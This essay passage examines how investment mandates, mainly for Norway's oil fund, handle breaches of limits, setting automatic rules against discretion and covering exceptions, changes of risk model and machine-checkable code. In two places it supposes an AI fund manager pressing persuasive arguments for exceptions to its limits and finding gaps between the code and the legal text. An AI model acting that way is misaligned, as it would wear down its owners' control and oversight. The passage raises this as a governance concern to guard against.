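Norway relies mostly on judgement. Under the Ministry of Finance's 2017 English text, the bank must assess without undue delay how to return within the limits in an "appropriate and cost-effective manner", and inform the Ministry of material breaches. The original 2010 clause and the current Norwegian one have the same meaning. Read literally, the clause requires an assessment but sets no deadline for returning within the limits. By November 2019 the Ministry had extended it to the rules on what the fund may own. It now applies, for example, when a foreign company in the fund moves its head office to Norway, because the fund may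 not own Norwegian companies.

EU law is somewhat firmer. Under the 2009 directive on UCITS, the type of fund most often sold to ordinary savers, a fund that exceeds a limit for reasons beyond its control must make correcting the breach a priority when it sells, with due regard to its investors' interests. But the directive also sets no deadline, so a program could not determine from either text whether a fund that is still at 10.1 percent after three weeks has complied.

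The Norwegian mandate also sets a twelve-month deadline for selling newly reclassified oil producers. At the pace above, that is enough time to sell about 5 percent of a company, but not 9.7 percent.

Judgement makes most sense for assets that are slow to sell, such as the shops that take the oil fund over its Board's limit on retail property. To get back under the limit by selling shops alone, the fund would have to sell about NOK 27 billion of them, and buyers who knew it was in a hurry would offer less. Waiting is probably right, but the owner should be able to see that somebody decided to wait, and why. NBIM must record every breach of the Ministry's and the Board's mandates as an incident and report it to the Executive Board. The Ministry hears only about material breaches, and the clause doesn't define "material". Since the Ministry may request any data, it could ask for the whole list,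 with the cause of each breach and the plan for ending it.

The owner also has to prevent managers from creating passive breaches on purpose. A manager who wants more than 10 percent of a company could buy up to 9.99 percent after the company announces a buyback, then wait for the buyback to push the stake over the limit. The mandate could treat the breach as active if the fund bought any of the company's shares after the announcement. For active breaches, the usual remedy is to reverse the trade at once and make the manager pay for any loss. That works with a private firm, but the Norwegian state owns Norges Bank, so a payment from the bank would mostly move the state's money from one account to another.

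### Selling into a falling market

Automatic sales do the most damage when the limit is on volatility. Suppose a fund of 100 holds 60 in shares and 40 in bonds, and its volatility may not exceed 12 percent. If shares have a volatility of 20 percent and the bonds hardly fluctuate, the fund is at its limit. Shares then fall by 20 percent, to 48, and their forecast volatility rises to 30 percent. The fund is now worth 88 and may hold only 40 percent of that in shares, or 35.2, so it has to sell 12.8. If shares later return to their old price, the fund will be worth 96.8, instead of the 100 it would have been worth without the sale.

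Other funds with the same rule would be selling at the same time. Their sales lower prices and raise volatility further, which forces more sales.

Norway limits relative volatility, so a breach would require the oil fund to shrink its departures from the index, but not necessarily its total shareholding. The timing of those cuts can be just as bad. If a fund's relative volatility had started 2020 at 1.0 and risen in the same proportion as the oil fund's did when property shares collapsed, it would have reached 1.48. An automatic rule would then have required the fund to cut its active weights by 16 percent, probably by selling those shares.

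An exact rule can also make a fund buy in a falling market. If shares fall by 10 percent and bonds hold their value, the share of equities in the oil fund's index drops from 70 to 67.7 percent. That is more than two percentage points below target, which triggers rebalancing, and the fund buys shares to follow its index. This rule is as mechanical as a volatility limit, so an owner who worries about forced selling should look at what each limit measures before giving up automatic rules altogether.

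### The relief of April 2020

European banks faced the same problem when the coronavirus pandemic began. In simplified terms, a bank that used its own model for trading risk needed capital equal to its value at risk times a multiplier of at least 3. Supervisors could raise the multiplier in case the model underestimated risk, and it rose automatically, by up to 1, when losses exceeded the model's forecasts too often.

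Suppose a bank has a value at risk of €10 million and a multiplier of 3.5, including 0.5 that its supervisors added, so it needs €35 million of capital. Market turmoil doubles the value at risk, and six days of unexpectedly large losses add another 0.5 to the multiplier. The bank now needs €80 million, and if it can't find the money, it has to cut its trading just as its customers are looking for buyers for their shares and bonds.

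On 16 April 2020 the European Central Bank temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier set by supervisors to compensate for increases in the automatic part. In the example, the multiplier would return to 3.5 and the requirement would fall to €70 million, which would still fully reflect the higher value at risk. The ECB (2020) wanted to keep banks trading and to stop its own rules from amplifying the turmoil, and it promised to review the decision after six months.

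The ECB kept control of the exception. It announced the relief publicly and applied it to the part of the formula already left to supervisors. Citigroup had loosened one of its own trading controls a month earlier, also because of the turmoil, and never reviewed it.

However, the ECB reduced a safety margin when there was new evidence that banks needed it. The multiplier compensates for models that understate risk, and the large losses indicated that some models had done so. Banks that expect similar help in the next crisis also have less reason to hold spare capital.

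### Strict limits and discretion

Strict automatic limits are predictable and hard to negotiate away. A manager in breach usually knows the market better than the ministry does and can argue that it is a bad time to sell. That is often true, which makes it an effective excuse. An AI manager could produce a persuasive case for an exception every time it reached a limit. If the response is fixed in advance, nobody has to judge these arguments during a crisis.

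But other traders can also predict the response. If they know that a fund must sell 15 percent of a company by a certain date, they can sell first and buy the shares back from the fund at a lower price. And if a rule is too harsh, the owner may suspend it under pressure the first time it applies. The owner is then using discretion anyway, with less preparation than if the mandate had provided for it.

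The best argument for discretion is that some events make a rule impossible to follow. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Moscow exchange stopped trading in shares, and Russia then barred many foreign investors from selling. The oil fund could not have sold its Russian shares even if an automatic rule had required it to, and Norway's Ministry of Finance has exempted those shares from its ban on Russian securities. The Ministry was still amending that section of the mandate in December 2024, and backdated the change to 28 February 2022. A program that had checked the fund every day would have to recheck nearly three years of results under the amended rule.

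A manager can abuse discretion more easily by adding risk than by being slow to reduce it. A sensible compromise is an automatic freeze, in which the engine blocks any order that would take the fund further over a limit it has already exceeded. The freeze doesn't force any sales, but it will occasionally block a useful trade. The manager then has a few days to explain the breach and a few weeks to present a plan, and only the owner can extend these deadlines.

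Existing rules contain part of this. Folketrygdfondet, which manages Norway's smaller sister fund, adopted a limit in 2017 on its expected shortfall relative to its index. The limit is 9 percentage points and is worded as an aim. The chief executive must inform the board if extreme markets could cause a breach. Norges Bank's chief executive must also recommend measures in such a case. Both arrangements take the decision away from the people who chose the positions, but keep it inside the institution that manages the fund.

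### Who can change what

Freezes and deadlines do little if the manager can change the limit. Norway divides the power to change the rules among several bodies.

| Rule | Who decides | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The Ministry's 8 numerical limits | The Ministry | The Storting endorses the most important choices |
| The Executive Board's 42 limits | The Board | The Ministry normally sees changes three weeks before |
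| Method for expected relative volatility | The bank | The Ministry must approve it |
| Method for expected shortfall | The Board | The bank publishes its principles |
| Companies in the index | Index providers, within the Ministry's rules | The Ministry may attend the bank's meetings with them |

The manager's own Board sets most of the limits. It could end the excess in retail property by raising the maximum from 30 to 40 percent. The mandate requires the Board to show the Ministry the new limit three weeks in advance, but not to obtain approval. The Ministry, as owner, could object or write its own limit into the mandate, so it can overrule the Board if it reviews the change in that time.

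Under the rule in the last row, Norges Bank must clear with the Ministry any views it wants to put to index providers that could affect what the indices contain. A manager that influenced index providers could reduce its measured risk without trading. Suppose a fund has 0.5 percent of its money in a company outside the index. If the index provider adds the company with a weight of 0.4 percent, the fund's active weight in it falls from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points.

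The manager also advises on its own limits. In 2013 the Ministry asked Norges Bank to assess whether the limits were "appropriately formulated" and suited its strategies, according to the bank's *Framework for the management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2014). The bank's advice is useful because it knows which clauses cause trouble, but an independent second opinion can be hard to find in a small country. Svein Gjedrem, who chaired the committee that recently proposed giving the bank more responsibility for following up companies, is a former governor of the bank, according to NHH. But the committee had eight other members, and its proposals aren't binding.

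Exceptions also change rules, but less visibly. Under its original 2010 mandate, Finansdepartementet could let the bank deviate from the provisions in special cases, and the 2019 version kept that power. The power belongs to the owner's side, as the premise requires, but the clause sets no maximum duration for an exception and doesn't require the Ministry to publish it or give reasons.

Nigeria shows how exceptions can grow. Its pension regulator, PenCom, had already granted forbearance, a promise not to enforce a rule, for investments in companies that own the custodians of pension funds. The rule presumably exists so that savers' money doesn't support the firms meant to guard it. In July 2026, PenCom's *Extension of Regulatory Forbearance on Investments in Securities Issued by Parent Companies* (2026) extended the exception to a broader range of those companies' securities. Two months earlier,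 PenCom had considered a special dispensation for pension funds to buy shares in the Dangote refinery. G&BJournal (2026) reports that PenCom took into account the refinery's strategic importance and its benefits to the wider economy.

These may be good investments, but the wider economy is a separate consideration from the safety of pensions. A regulator that takes the economy into account once will find it harder to refuse the next large company. The Norwegian parliament has tried to rule out such considerations. Its *Innst. 418 S*, a committee document on the 2026 white paper, states that the fund is not a tool for any political goal other than long-term saving.

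A machine-checkable mandate could make exceptions easier to control. Each exception would be a separate rule in the code, with a named company or limit, a reason, a start date and an end date. After the end date, the ordinary limit would apply again unless the Ministry acted. A public register of these rules would let the Storting see how many there were.

Replacing the risk model can end a breach just as an exception would, as happened at JPMorgan. Norges Bank must explain such a change and keep reporting figures from the old method for two years. The 2010 text required those figures only in the next four quarterly reports.

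The rule makes a change visible but doesn't settle which figure counts. Suppose the new method gives an expected relative volatility of 1.10 and the old one gives 1.40. With a limit of 1.25, the bank complies under the new method but not under the old one. The owner could use the higher figure for the first year, so that a change of model could never end a breach by itself. Two years may also be too short, because two methods can give similar figures through years of calm markets and differ only in a crisis. Before approving a new method, the Ministry should ask for both sets of figures for past crises such as March 2020.

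### When the code and the text disagree

Sooner or later the program will permit something that the legal text forbids, or the reverse. The owner should decide beforehand which one prevails.

If the code prevails, the manager always knows which rules apply, but any programming mistake becomes binding. In 2016, the terms of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, gave its code priority over any description of it. Within weeks an attacker used a flaw in the code to divert about a third of the money, and could argue that the terms allowed it. Most of Ethereum's users then set aside the code's priority and agreed to change the blockchain's records so that investors could get their money back.

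If the legal text prevails over the code, a coding mistake can't override the legislature, but any blocked order can lead to a legal dispute. A manager could argue that its 10.1 percent holding is really 9.7 percent because the text doesn't mention cancelled shares.

The code can determine whether an order goes through today, while the text determines what the rule is. If the engine blocks an order that the manager thinks is legal, the order waits for the Ministry to decide, which it must do within a fixed number of days. If the engine allows an order that the text forbids, the manager is not to blame unless it knew the order was forbidden. The manager must report any gap it finds between the code and the text, and may not exploit that gap in the meantime. This duty matters more with an AI manager, which may find many gaps, so its operators would have to search its logs for them.

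Amendments will be a common source of disagreement. When the Ministry replaced the fund's ethical guidelines in November 2025, it amended the mandate on the same day, according to Finansdepartementet's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland*. The amended mandate still refers to the old guidelines as they read up to 6 November, so a program that always loaded the guidelines in force would have applied the wrong document from 7 November. If programmers need a week to encode and test such a change, the Ministry has to specify who checks the new rule by hand until they finish.

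### Approving rules that few members can read

Few members of the Storting could read the code, so it is unclear how much their approval would mean. They already endorse things they haven't read in full, including an index that depends on the methods of two commercial providers. Parliament could hardly review every version of the code either, since the Ministry amended the mandate 16 times between December 2010 and June 2017, or about once every five months.

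A formal vote on the code could even do harm. If the Storting had approved a program that counted shares instead of votes because of a programmer's mistake, the bank could argue that parliament had chosen that reading, even though nobody in the chamber had noticed it.

The Storting would do better to endorse the text together with a short list of decided cases, like the one about 95 shares with half of the votes. If the program's answer to any of these cases differs from the decided one, the program is wrong, and people can see this without reading the code.

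The Storting would still need somebody who can read the code and does not answer to the Ministry or the bank. The Supervisory Council, which already reports to the Storting, could employ a few programmers. They could test every new version against the decided cases and publish its digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. The bank's engine would have to match that fingerprint each morning before it accepted orders.
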